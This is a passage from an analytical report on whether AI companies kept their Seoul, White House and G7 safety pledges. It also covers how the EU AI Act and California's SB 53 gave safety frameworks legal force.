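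The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test just after the deadline. It found that ten of the first 16 signatories had missed some part of the pledge, including Meta and xAI, although both had published frameworks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group found the risk thresholds vague even at companies that had met the rest of the pledge.

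By June 2026 little had changed. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers seven signatories and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Anthropic and Meta had substantially put their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on it. These ratings rest partly on what the companies told the institute. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, were 16 months late.

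### How much the frameworks commit anyone to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These low scores partly reflect a deliberately demanding standard, since the other industries had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything. (The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework that came third, from G42 of the United Arab Emirates.)

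The scores cover what companies wrote, and their practice can be worse. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document containing them. Its draft framework included specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

Google DeepMind also made its framework less precise. One version listed the ability to double the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous capability. The next version referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". That version also let the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk compared with competitors' models.

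Companies have since backed away from the promise to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and published a long explanation. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five from 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they would support a pause if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

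This is close to what Downs and colleagues would have predicted. Most of the companies kept the easy part of the pledge, and the leading ones gave up the difficult part when they thought rivals would not match it. The companies' new position also returns the problem to governments, because only governments could arrange and check a pause that covers both countries.

### The White House pledges

The companies' 2023 promises to the White House show what happens to a pledge with no deadline and no required output, although they were not made at a summit. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company ran a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for public evidence from each of the 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored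 every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which had three questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of them, Google and Amazon met one, and the other eleven companies met none:

(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) ≈ 17%

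The scores measure what companies disclosed. Some companies may protect their model weights well but say nothing about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. A few high scores are also hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that make neither got full marks.

Other promises were too vague to check. The companies promised to work on "protecting children", for example, without saying what that involved. Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept its promise, and that companies report, perhaps after six months, what they did differently because of the promise. Such reports would directly address whether the summit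 changed what companies did, though companies would have an incentive to exaggerate.

### The G7's code of conduct

The G7 tried to solve the reporting problem. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it issued the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary list of 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. It later asked the OECD to find ways to monitor who followed the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations and launched it in February 2025. In it, organisations describe how they assess risks, secure their systems, report incidents and share information.

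The OECD publishes the answers in full, but nobody checks them. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The system has a common set of questions and publishes the results, but it lacks the outside reviewers who made the FATF's reports hard to ignore.

The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed by mid-2026, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. The OECD launched a simpler version in May 2026, and OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it. The list includes Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, as well as a school and the operator of the Paris metro, but not Anthropic or Google. Wider participation may spread good habits among smaller firms,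 but the number of reports is a poor guide to the practices of the few developers whose models pose the most severe risks.

### From pledge to law

The EU and California both gave safety frameworks a legal role in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

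| | Seoul pledge | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the framework | The public | The EU's AI Office | The public |
| Who decides what is in it | The company, under broad headings | The company, to criteria in the code | The company, on subjects the law lists |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | None | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

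New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Voluntary pledges had not led every developer to adopt a reporting requirement of its own. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

The laws copied only part of the Seoul pledge. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it will handle its thresholds but does not forbid it from releasing a model that crosses them. The European code comes closer to the pledge because signatories agree to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, although the AI Office can challenge their judgement.

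Not every company that signed the Seoul pledge accepted the European version. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Mistral signed even though it had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul. It may still be complying with the code, which requires it to send its framework to the AI Office, whereas the Seoul pledge required it to tell the public.

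### Did the idea come from Seoul?

Two laws contain evidence that lawmakers built on what companies were already doing. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California legislature describes publishing frameworks as a practice that major developers had adopted voluntarily. Under the AI Act, those drafting the European code had to take international approaches into account. However, neither passage singles out Seoul, and the practice of publishing frameworks began before the summit there.

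Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind four days before the Seoul summit. The pledge largely asked other companies to do what these three had done. (Anthropic's policy did come out less than two months before the Bletchley Park summit, which may have influenced its timing.)

Lawmakers had also started work before the Seoul summit. The EU had already settled the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, and in February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener had introduced a bill that would have required developers to write a safety protocol. The governor vetoed it that September, and Wiener then wrote SB 53. Both jurisdictions would therefore probably have required something similar without the summit.

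The Seoul pledge's most likely contribution was to make the laws easier to pass and to comply with. In May 2024 a company could have argued that frameworks suited only three unusual developers. A year later twelve companies had one, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a measure, it becomes harder for others to call that measure impractical. This effect on state action is plausible but modest, and testimony from legislators or officials that the pledge changed their minds would make it more convincing.

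The laws' effect on companies is easier to trace. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that explains how it will report incidents under the Californian and European rules. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

But SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it makes them liable to fines for breaking their own frameworks. A company that writes "we will pause" takes a legal risk it could avoid by writing "we may consider pausing". The retreat at xAI and Google DeepMind began before the law took effect, so the law can't be the main cause there. The European approach has less of this problem, because a regulator that sets its own criteria can reject a framework that promises too little.
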